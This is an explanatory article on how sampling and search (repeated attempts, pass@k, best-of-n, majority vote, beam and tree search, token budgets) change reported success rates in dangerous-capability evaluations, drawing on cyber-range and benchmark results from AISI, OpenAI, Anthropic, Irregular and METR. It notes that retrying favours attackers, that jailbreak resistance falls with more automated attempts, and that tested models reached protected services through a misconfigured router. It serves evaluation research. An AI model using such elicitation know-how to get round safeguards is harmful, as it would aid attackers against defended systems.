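# Sampling and Search in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations: How Repeated Attempts Change Measured Success

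## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or working out how to make a weapon. Evaluators give the model a task and check the result. Because a model rarely does the same thing twice, they usually let it try several times, and sometimes they search over many candidate answers and count only the best. The number of tries and the way of counting them can change the published result a lot, even if the model stays the same.

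In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. An attempt is one entire run of a model at a task, which other authors call a "rollout", "trajectory" or "trial". Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over all ten attempts, so the seven incomplete ones must have averaged about 18.

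Several success rates follow from those ten attempts. Take 3 in 10 at face value, so that the probability of success in a single attempt is p = 0.3, and suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt then succeeds 30% of the time. At least one of three succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. All three succeed with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The claim that Mythos Preview "solved" the range corresponds to yet another figure, the chance of at least one success in ten, which at p = 0.3 is 97%. (Ten attempts also pin p down only loosely: a true rate of 0.1 would still produce three or more successes about 7% of the time.)

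### What the tests are for

Developers run these tests largely to decide whether a model needs protective measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure at Google DeepMind. Staff define a capability threshold at which misuse could occur, tie it to a score on a set of tasks, and test how high the model can score. A low score supports an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. A high score means the developer has to add safeguards.

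OpenAI also uses thresholds. Its "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes, among other things, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level because the model's preliminary evaluation results were so strong.

The developer therefore needs an estimate of what a determined user could get out of the model, and an evaluator who gives up early will underestimate it. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, training or extra compute. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory flaw.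 Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold (the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps), and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The scaffold added 66 percentage points, and repeated attempts added the other 29.

Repeated attempts are therefore one form of elicitation, and an attacker can use them too. They need not be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on a much harder AISI network. Fifty runs at that price would cost $8,400.

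An evaluation also needs a grader, which determines whether an attempt is recorded as a success. In a capture-the-flag task, where the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, the grader only has to check that the submitted string matches the hidden one. For other tasks, the grader may be a test program, another language model or a human expert.

### Why attempts differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws the next token at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5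 changes them to roughly 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1.

In a long task, one different token early on can lead to a different command, a different reply from the computer, and eventually a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Results varied even at temperature 0, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In one set-up, the model Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten passes through the benchmark at that temperature.

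Temperature also affected how well the models performed. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same scaffold. So p depends on the model, its settings, its tools and the task.

### Single attempts, coverage and selected answers

The single-attempt success rate is p, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. Coverage, which the literature writes pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which one. To get from p to coverage, note that one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage is what remains:

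pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 2%, all k = 50 attempts fail with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. Coverage, the probability of at least one success, is therefore about 64%.

But someone who wants to use the result has fifty answers and needs one. The success rate of the selected answer is the probability that this one answer is correct. It depends on the selector, which is whatever picks among the candidates during the run, such as the model's own probabilities, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), a test or a person. Picking at random from the fifty gives a correct answer 2% of the time, the same as a single attempt, while a perfect selector gives one 64% of the time. Most real selectors presumably fall somewhere between, though one that favors plausible wrong answers can do worse than random picking.

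| Quantity | Probability that... | Value at p = 2%, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt success rate | one attempt succeeds | 2% |
| Coverage (pass@k) | at least one of the 50 succeeds | about 64% |
| Success rate of the selected answer | the one answer picked from the 50 is correct | 2% with a blind pick, 64% with a perfect selector |

The selector and the grader are easy to confuse because the same test can do both jobs, but the evaluator's grader may rely on an answer key that no attacker has. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two conditions. In one, the model could submit answers repeatedly but was told only that its answer had been saved, so it had to judge for itself when it had solved the task. In the other, it received oracle feedback, meaning that the evaluators used the true answer to tell it whether each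 submission was correct. The attempt stopped at the first correct submission, so the answer key served as the selector. The paper's cyber results come only from runs with oracle feedback. This seems fairly harmless for that kind of task, because someone who has taken over a network generally knows they have succeeded.

Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass^k for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time, and pass@k when one success is enough. Attackers more often need only one success.

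The coverage formula applies to one task at a time, and using it with a success rate averaged over many tasks can give a badly wrong result. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview had an average single-attempt success rate of 34.4%. If every task had that same rate, the model would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues, using an estimator suited to a limited number of runs, found 52.9% for at least one success and 15.5% for five. The model solved some tasks nearly always and others nearly never, and retrying makes little difference on either kind.

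### When a high coverage figure is inflated

The 64% in the example is accurate for someone who can make fifty attempts, whose successes are real, and who will recognise a success. It is inflated if any of these conditions fails or if a reader mistakes it for a different measure. Coverage is meant to be higher than p, so the gap between them is not an error.

False successes are the clearest example. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a model that cannot do the task will be credited with at least one success in fifty attempts about 40% of the time.

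Suppose instead that the successes are real but hard to spot, as in a task that asks for a laboratory protocol, where checking each candidate takes weeks of bench work. Fifty protocols that include one good one are little more useful than a single protocol to a person who has time to check only one. Coverage would still be 64%, but it would be close to meaningless for this person.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% and at least one success on 9 of 10 scenarios. Both figures are correct, but anyone who misread the second as a 90% chance that a given attack works would overstate that chance by about half.

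How many attempts an attacker can make depends on the target. AISI's April range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the only loss from a failed attempt was the compute it used. On a monitored network, an early failure may get the intruder locked out, and p is then the better guide. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of the software on their own machine can't be locked out this way and can keep trying until they run out of money.

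### What successes and failures establish

A real success shows that the capability exists, at least under the conditions of the test. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound. AISI, for example, concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. It left open whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

By December 2026, two models had succeeded in every completed run of a harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke through a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 and 12 of 12. At these rates, it makes little difference whether one reports single attempts or coverage, and the doubt is instead about the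 task. AISI had meant the models to compromise the external machines first, but according to Help Net Security, a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without doing so.

Failures are much weaker evidence. If p is 5%, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 60% of the time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which suggests that its success rate in that set-up is low but cannot show that it is zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats this point formally, with a computable limit on how much reassurance a given number of trials can provide, even if every trial fails. More attempts raise the limit, but only for the set-up under test. Running GPT-4 Turbo many more times in its old scaffold would not have shown how it would perform in the new one.

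A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with the capability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a second AISI range built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. In later AISI tests, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. This does not prove that the April version could have finished Cooling Tower, but it shows how quickly a failure can become outdated. When a capable model scores 0% over many attempts, Anthropic advises checking the task first, because a broken task is the most likely explanation.

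Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had earlier made a milder version of the point, saying that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers have not noticed and calling evaluation necessary but not sufficient. AISI described even the December successes as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

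For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart allow that the evaluator only has to be better than the attackers at drawing out what the model can do, and need not find its absolute limit. Shah and colleagues' inability argument relies on a similar comparison, and they concede that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer did. Repeated attempts alone can give the attacker an advantage. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an evaluator who stops after ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes fifty has a 64% chance of at least one success.

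## How do evaluators sample and search?

The attacker with fifty attempts and the evaluator with ten both used the simplest procedure, which is to run the model again from the start. An evaluator can also have the model write many answers and submit only one, pick among candidate actions in the middle of a run, search through partial answers, or let the model try again after a failed submission. These procedures use the extra computation in different places and require different information, so two scores may not be comparable even when they come from the same model and task.

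### Independent attempts

For each attempt, the evaluator resets the environment, runs the model until the attempt ends, and has the grader record success or failure. An any-success rule counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, so the result measures coverage and needs no selector to choose among attempts.

Running k attempts costs k times as much as running one, unless the evaluator stops at the first success. An evaluator who does so makes attempt j only if the previous j − 1 attempts all failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(j − 1) if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Adding these probabilities from j = 1 to k gives the expected number of attempts, (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p. With p = 2% and a limit of fifty attempts, that is about 32. Running all fifty at once on separate copies of the environment is faster but loses the saving from stopping early.

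The measure an evaluator reports depends on how they score the attempts as well as how many they run. An evaluator who runs thirty attempts per task and publishes the average success rate is still estimating pass@1, only with less noise, while one who runs five and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is reporting pass@5.

### Best-of-n with a selector

In best-of-n sampling, the model produces n complete answers, a selector scores each one, and only the highest-scoring answer goes to the grader. Suppose a model writes four exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a reward model scores them 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. If the exploit that scored 0.9 fails, the result is a failure, even if the one that scored 0.6 would have worked.

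With two candidates the effect of the selector is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that the selector picks the correct answer when exactly one of the two is correct. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), so the selected answer is correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)q

At p = 0.3, the success rate is 0.09 + 0.42q. A selector that chooses at random (q = 0.5) gives 30%, the same as a single attempt. One that is right 80% of the time gives about 43%, and a perfect one gives 51%, the coverage of two attempts. If q is below 0.5, the success rate is lower than with a single attempt.

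Selectors differ greatly in the information they use. Anyone who runs the model can use its token probabilities. A reward model adds information learned from examples of good and bad answers, and a test can check whether an exploit works by running it against a local copy of the target. The total work is generating n answers and checking each one, and each check may take seconds for an exploit but weeks for a laboratory protocol.

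### Majority vote

In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, the model answers the same question n times, and the evaluator groups identical answers and sends the most common one to the grader. This takes about n times as much compute as one answer, and the evaluator can choose using only the answers, without an outside judge. But the answers have to be short enough to match exactly, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Fifty exploits will probably all differ, so none would be the most common.

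Voting amplifies whatever the model answers most often. In a vote among five independent answers to a two-option question, a model that is right 60% of the time produces a correct majority 68% of the time, while one that is right 40% of the time does so only 32% of the time. Coverage for the weaker model would be 92%, because coverage requires only one of the five answers to be correct.

Evaluators can also use voting to set the human baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a threshold of 80% for a 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge. This "consensus" baseline comes from taking the most common expert response to each question. A group's vote often scores higher than its typical member, so a model that scores slightly below this threshold might still outscore most of the individual experts.

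### Choosing at each step of a run

An agent works through a task in steps, issuing a command and reading the reply before issuing the next. The evaluator can have the model propose n actions at each step instead of repeating the entire run. The selector picks one, the software executes only that one, and the model continues from the result. The grader marks the single resulting run.

Sampling several actions at each step and choosing the best can help far more than repeating entire runs. Suppose a task has ten steps, a proposed action is right 80% of the time, and one wrong action ruins the run. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 29%. If the model instead proposes three actions at each step and a perfect selector chooses among them, a step fails only when all three proposals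 are wrong, which happens 0.8% of the time, and the run succeeds about 92% of the time. Both procedures generate at most thirty actions.

A perfect selector has to identify a good action before anyone has seen the result, which is harder than checking a finished exploit. A human expert can choose the action, as in expert best-of-N, a method for estimating very low success rates, but the result then depends partly on the expert's skill. The procedure needs only one copy of the environment, but the software doesn't go back to try the rejected actions.

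### Beam search and tree search

Beam search applies a similar idea to text, usually one token at a time, and keeps several partial answers at once. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (Shaham and Levy, 2021) describes the standard version. At each step, the algorithm lists every one-token extension of its current partial answers, ranks them by total probability, and keeps only the best few. The number it keeps is the beam width. A finished answer stays in the beam as long as it ranks among the best. The search ends when every answer in the beam is finished or when it reaches a length limit, and the software typically returns the top-ranked answer.

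Suppose a model is writing a two-word phrase. For the first word it gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "a" 0.4 and "one" 0.1. After "the", it gives "red" 0.4, "old" 0.3 and "big" 0.3. After "a", it gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. The probability of a phrase is the product of its two word probabilities.

| Step | Beam width 1 keeps | Beam width 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First word | "the" (0.50) | "the" (0.50), "a" (0.40) |
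| Second word | "the red" (0.20) | "a dog" (0.36), "the red" (0.20) |

At width 1, the search keeps only "the", and the best phrase it can reach is "the red", at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. At width 2, it also keeps "a" and finds "a dog", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. This is the most probable phrase, since anything that starts with "one" has a probability of at most 0.1. In a longer text, the search may miss the most probable answer, because it can't return to a partial answer that it has dropped from the beam, however probable the continuations.

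Real systems add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities, because the product of hundreds of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. In natural logarithms, the sum for "a dog" is 0.92 + 0.11 ≈ 1.02 (the terms are rounded), and the sum for "the red" is 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61. A lower sum means a higher probability, so "a dog" still ranks above "the red".

The computation grows roughly in proportion to the beam width. One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so a beam of width 2 takes two passes per step even if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Beam search selects text using only those probabilities. It chose "A dog" because the model gave that text a higher probability, which doesn't make it correct. Widening the beam beyond a modest number often makes the output worse. Beam search also involves no random draws,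 so running it fifty times would give essentially the same answer each time.

Beam search is hard to use with agents. Once two partial answers lead to different commands, each needs its own copy of the environment, and an outside evaluator may not have access to the token probabilities. No evaluator in the dangerous-capability evaluations discussed below reports a beam search over token probabilities. They mostly sample complete attempts at random. This set of evaluations is small, though, so other evaluators may use beam search for this purpose.

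Tree search is more flexible. The software records and scores the branches it has explored, and can return to an earlier one when the current branch goes badly. A branch can be a string of tokens or something larger, such as an entire program. AIDE, a scaffold for machine-learning tasks, drafts several programs, runs them, and then repairs or improves the promising ones. It selects programs by their measured results, which are usually much better evidence than the probability of the text. The computation required depends on how many branches the software opens and how long each takes to run.

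### Several submissions in one attempt

An evaluator can also let the agent submit, see the result, and submit again within the same attempt. This takes little extra work because the agent keeps what it has already worked out. But the submissions aren't independent, so the coverage formula doesn't apply. A useful error message can make the next submission much more likely to succeed, and a mistaken idea can carry over into all the later ones.

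The feedback helps more when the answer is easier to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an agent that knows nothing but is told whether each answer is right will succeed within three submissions 75% of the time. The same feedback barely helps an agent guess a long hidden string.

OpenAI uses limited feedback of this sort in MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems. The agent can make up to three "leaderboard" submissions, and it sees a score on the hidden test data after each one. This feedback resembles the public leaderboard in a real competition, but the agent can use it to tune its solution to the test data, so its final score may be somewhat higher than it would be on fresh data.

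RE-Bench combines visible scores with repeated attempts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published it in 2024 to compare agents with human experts at AI research engineering. The benchmark has seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. Each task is scored on a scale with no pass mark, where the starting code scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and better work can score higher. In most of the tasks, the agent can run the scoring program at any time to see its score.

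METR reports a best-of-k figure for these tasks. It divides a fixed total time budget into k attempts and records the highest score. An eight-hour budget could cover one eight-hour attempt or sixteen half-hour ones. The scoring program both selects the best attempt and grades it. That seems fair for a task like speeding up GPU code, since anyone doing the work for real can time the code and keep the fastest version.

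With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts, but with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents. METR used best-of-k for both groups, so a difference in scoring method doesn't explain the reversal.

### What developers and institutes report

Some developers still count a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. OpenAI does this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working exploits. The model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit for it if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, meaning that an attacker can run code of their choice.

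Otherwise the score depends on 16 "capability flags", which are milestones on the way to a complete exploit. The evaluators count the distinct flags that the model demonstrated across all five attempts and divide by 16. If one attempt demonstrates flags 1 to 6 and another demonstrates flags 1 to 4 plus 7 and 8, the score for that flaw is 8 out of 16, or 50%, although neither attempt demonstrated more than 6. This follows the benchmark's intended scoring and makes sense as a measure of which techniques the model can carry out, but not as a description of a single run.

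GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. A perfect score requires only one success in five attempts at each flaw, so a model can earn it despite many failed attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts at a given flaw would succeed about 97% of the time, and all 41 flaws would earn full credit about 27% of the time. At a 60% success rate, all 41 would earn full credit about two-thirds of the time. Astra's single-attempt success rate may well be much higher, but we can't determine it from the 100% score.

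For SRE-Bench, which asks the model to reverse-engineer 262 compiled programs, OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4. A program counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives set for it. At pass@4, Astra solved 99.2% (260 of the 262) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI also adds up the tokens used over all four trials. OpenAI's definition of pass@4 is slightly ambiguous, because "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials" could mean the best result on each program or the best of four passes through the entire benchmark. The name pass@4 suggests the best result on each program, which gives a higher score than the best single pass if the model solves different programs in different passes.

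Irregular, the outside company that reported the earlier results of a 59% average and 9 of 10 scenarios solved, also reports both average success rates and the number of tasks solved for its Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 narrower tasks. Astra solved 20 of them, but its average success rate in the evasion category was only 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. A reader who saw only "20 of 22" would probably not guess that the evasion rate had barely changed.

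In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind counted a capture-the-flag challenge as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of N attempts, with N between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. Giving harder challenges more attempts is sensible if the question is whether the model can ever solve them. But it makes the number of solved challenges difficult to convert into a success rate, because N varies between challenges.

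Anthropic has used single-attempt averages on Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on the cyber chapter of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges at default temperature and top_p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together cover a chosen share of the total probability. Mythos Preview solved every challenge in all ten attempts. The older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89% over thirty attempts per challenge. If Anthropic had reported pass@30, Opus 4.5 might also have scored close to 100%, and much of the difference between the models would have disappeared.

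Summaries often leave out details about sampling. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 ranks the model against its predecessors on cyber evaluations without giving scores or numbers of attempts. Readers have to go to the individual evaluations to find out what kind of success rate the ranking is based on.

AISI uses averages for short tasks and raw counts for long ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow tasks. GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the hardest tier, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI reported at the time that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. A raw count like this is hard to misread because it gives both the number of successes and the number of attempts.

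Even a raw count depends on which attempts evaluators include. AISI's result of 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy excludes a twelfth run. Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut that run short. Excluding it seems right, since the model didn't fail, but counting it as a failure would have lowered the success rate to 92%. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also reports that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the counts don't show how the publicly deployed versions would perform.

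| Test and evaluator | What earns credit | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Anthropic | Each of 10 attempts counts equally | 100% pass@1 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI | Full exploit in any of 5 attempts, otherwise pooled milestones | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SRE-Bench, OpenAI | All six objectives met | pass@1, and 99.2% at pass@4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| CyScenarioBench, Irregular | Average over attempts, and at least one success | 59%, and 9 of 10 scenarios (GPT-6 Astra) |
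| Capture-the-flag suite, Google DeepMind | Success in any of 5 to 30 attempts | Number of challenges solved (Gemini 2.5) |
| The Last Ones, AISI | All 32 steps completed | 2 of 10 attempts (GPT-5.5) |
| Zero Energy, AISI | Simulated network compromised | 12 of 12 attempts (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| RE-Bench, METR | Highest score among k attempts | Best score for a given time budget |

The OpenAI rows describe the company's practice as of September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published since then, separates the evaluations that inform the company's judgement about the Critical cyber level from "additional informational assessments". This distinction is useful because a generous counting rule matters more when a decision depends on the test.

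### Best results that don't come from repeated attempts

Evaluators can also take the best result across different versions of a model. For a test of protein-function prediction, OpenAI tried both the ordinary GPT-6 Astra and a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. They scored 0.40 and 0.35, and OpenAI reported the higher score in its table. Both were well below the threshold of 0.60, so the choice didn't affect the conclusion. When results are close to a threshold, taking the maximum makes it more likely that the reported score will cross it by luck.

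How evaluators score refusals can matter more than the number of attempts. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge with the 80% consensus threshold, Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly, which is below the threshold. OpenAI also calculates an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a success, and this raised the result to 90%, above the threshold. The difference corresponds to 16 refusals on a 60-question test. The adjustment is cautious because a model might be able to answer a question that it refuses, and OpenAI presents the adjusted score as an upper bound.

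News reports sometimes select a best result themselves. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* bases its headline on the fastest of the twelve Zero Energy runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took about 15 hours and cost more than three times as much. An attacker who starts one run should expect a time and cost closer to the median.

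When evaluators test a model's defences, more attempts make the model less likely to pass. OpenAI tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse, by giving an automated attacker n attempts. The model passes only if it withstands all n. Its chance of passing is pass^k with each resisted attack counted as a success, which equals one minus the attacker's coverage. If each attack had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the model would withstand all of 100 attacks only 37% of the time.

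### When one attempt already contains many

All of these counts depend on what the evaluator calls an attempt, and some products do a lot of sampling within a single attempt. Google has described the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models as generating many ideas in parallel and comparing or combining them before it answers. An evaluator who sends it one question and gets one answer will record one attempt, although the answer may have been selected through an internal best-of-n process.

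OpenAI tested Astra on a real web browser with a set-up that could run up to 64 subagents, which are additional instances of the model working on parts of the problem. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, against a build of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. This would ordinarily count as one attempt. Subagents can divide the work instead of all trying the same thing, so the run was not necessarily equivalent to taking the best of 64 attempts.

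Internal sampling can raise the measured single-attempt rate considerably. Suppose a product draws eight candidate answers, each with an independent 2% chance of being correct, and always selects a correct one if there is one. Its single-attempt success rate will be about 15%, and its pass@4 will be the coverage of 32 draws. The 15% is still the right figure for a person who uses the product once, but comparing it with the 2% of a model that draws a single answer would be misleading unless the comparison accounted for the computation each used.

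Search can also affect the solutions a model is compared against. To score MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI first uses a harness with extra computation to produce a collection of strong solutions. It then runs the model without that harness and reports where the model's solution ranks among them. The model's solution therefore doesn't benefit from the extra search, but it would rank lower if a stronger harness had produced better solutions for comparison.

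## How much do extra attempts and compute raise scores?

Giving a 2024 coding model 250 attempts per problem instead of one raised its score on a set of real software issues from 16% to 56%. Evaluators later tested much newer models on a harder set of issues. Nearly doubling the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt) raised their average score by 0.3 percentage points. The older model could solve many of the issues occasionally, so each new attempt gave it another chance. The newer models gained little from the larger budget because they already had enough tokens for almost every issue they were going to solve.

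### How coverage grows with the number of samples

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem on several sets of maths and programming problems. They stopped at 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues, because each sample was an entire agent run. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, rose smoothly with more samples for nearly every model. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH benchmark with one sample and 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming tasks, even with 10,000 samples.

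Repeated sampling also let a cheap model beat expensive ones. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, the model behind the 56% figure, solved 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

Brown and colleagues described most of their curves with the formula

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative constants fitted separately for each model and benchmark. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards 0 and coverage approaches 100%. For example, the curve that passes through the two SWE-bench Lite results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives coverage of about 32% at ten attempts and 50% at a hundred, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same number of percentage points over this range. The formula fitted some of the data poorly, most obviously the formal proofs in MiniF2F-MATH.

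This growth is slower than the coverage formula for a single task would suggest. In that formula, the chance that every attempt fails, (1 − p)^k, shrinks by the same factor with each extra attempt. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to how much tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty. The model soon solves the easy tasks at least once, so the remaining failures come increasingly from tasks with a very low p.

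Suppose the tasks in a benchmark have single-attempt success rates, p, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that a task remains unsolved after k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, which averages 1/(k + 1) across the tasks, so about 9% remain unsolved after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every task had p = 0.5, only 0.1% would remain unsolved after ten. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that average coverage follows a power law like the one Brown and colleagues found only if enough tasks have success rates near zero and the distribution of those rates also follows a power law.

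Tests on maths problems and jailbreak prompts supported the explanation. The chance of failure on each individual problem fell exponentially with more attempts, as the single-task formula predicts, even where the average fell more slowly. The average for Llama 3 8B did not show this slower fall, which also fits the explanation, because repeated jailbreak attempts eventually succeeded on every prompt and there were no extremely hard prompts to slow the average down.

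The slope of a coverage curve therefore depends on the task set as well as the model. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that benchmark designers don't usually choose the spread of task difficulty deliberately. So a curve from a maths benchmark is a poor guide to how fast coverage would grow on a set of attacks. Predicting any curve beyond the sampled range requires separate methods.

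These coverage figures also assume that someone can recognise a correct answer. Brown and colleagues counted a maths problem as solved if any sample matched the answer key. By this measure, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. When they used majority voting or a reward model to pick one answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A person who relied on either method would have missed almost all of the additional successes.

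### Larger token budgets

By 2026, models could work productively for millions of tokens, so evaluators had to decide how long each attempt should last as well as how many to run. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI studied both choices with 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. In their main experiment, they tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made five attempts at every task with oracle feedback and five without, all in the same simple scaffold.

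The researchers also reused AISI's cyber benchmark results for ten models on a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five models on The Last Ones. These runs had five attempts per task too, but all used oracle feedback.

Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, to 100 million on The Last Ones. Models can't read that much text at once, so when an attempt's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

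The researchers then compared scores at these large budgets with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically allow. For the two software benchmarks, they had to estimate the typical budget from published limits on time or number of steps.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
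| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget grew, because the budgets grew by very different amounts. TerminalBench scores rose only slightly, but the budget grew by only 37%. The rate of improvement was close to that of FrontierMath, although a rate estimated over such a small increase is rough. HealthBench scores barely rose with 625 times as many tokens.

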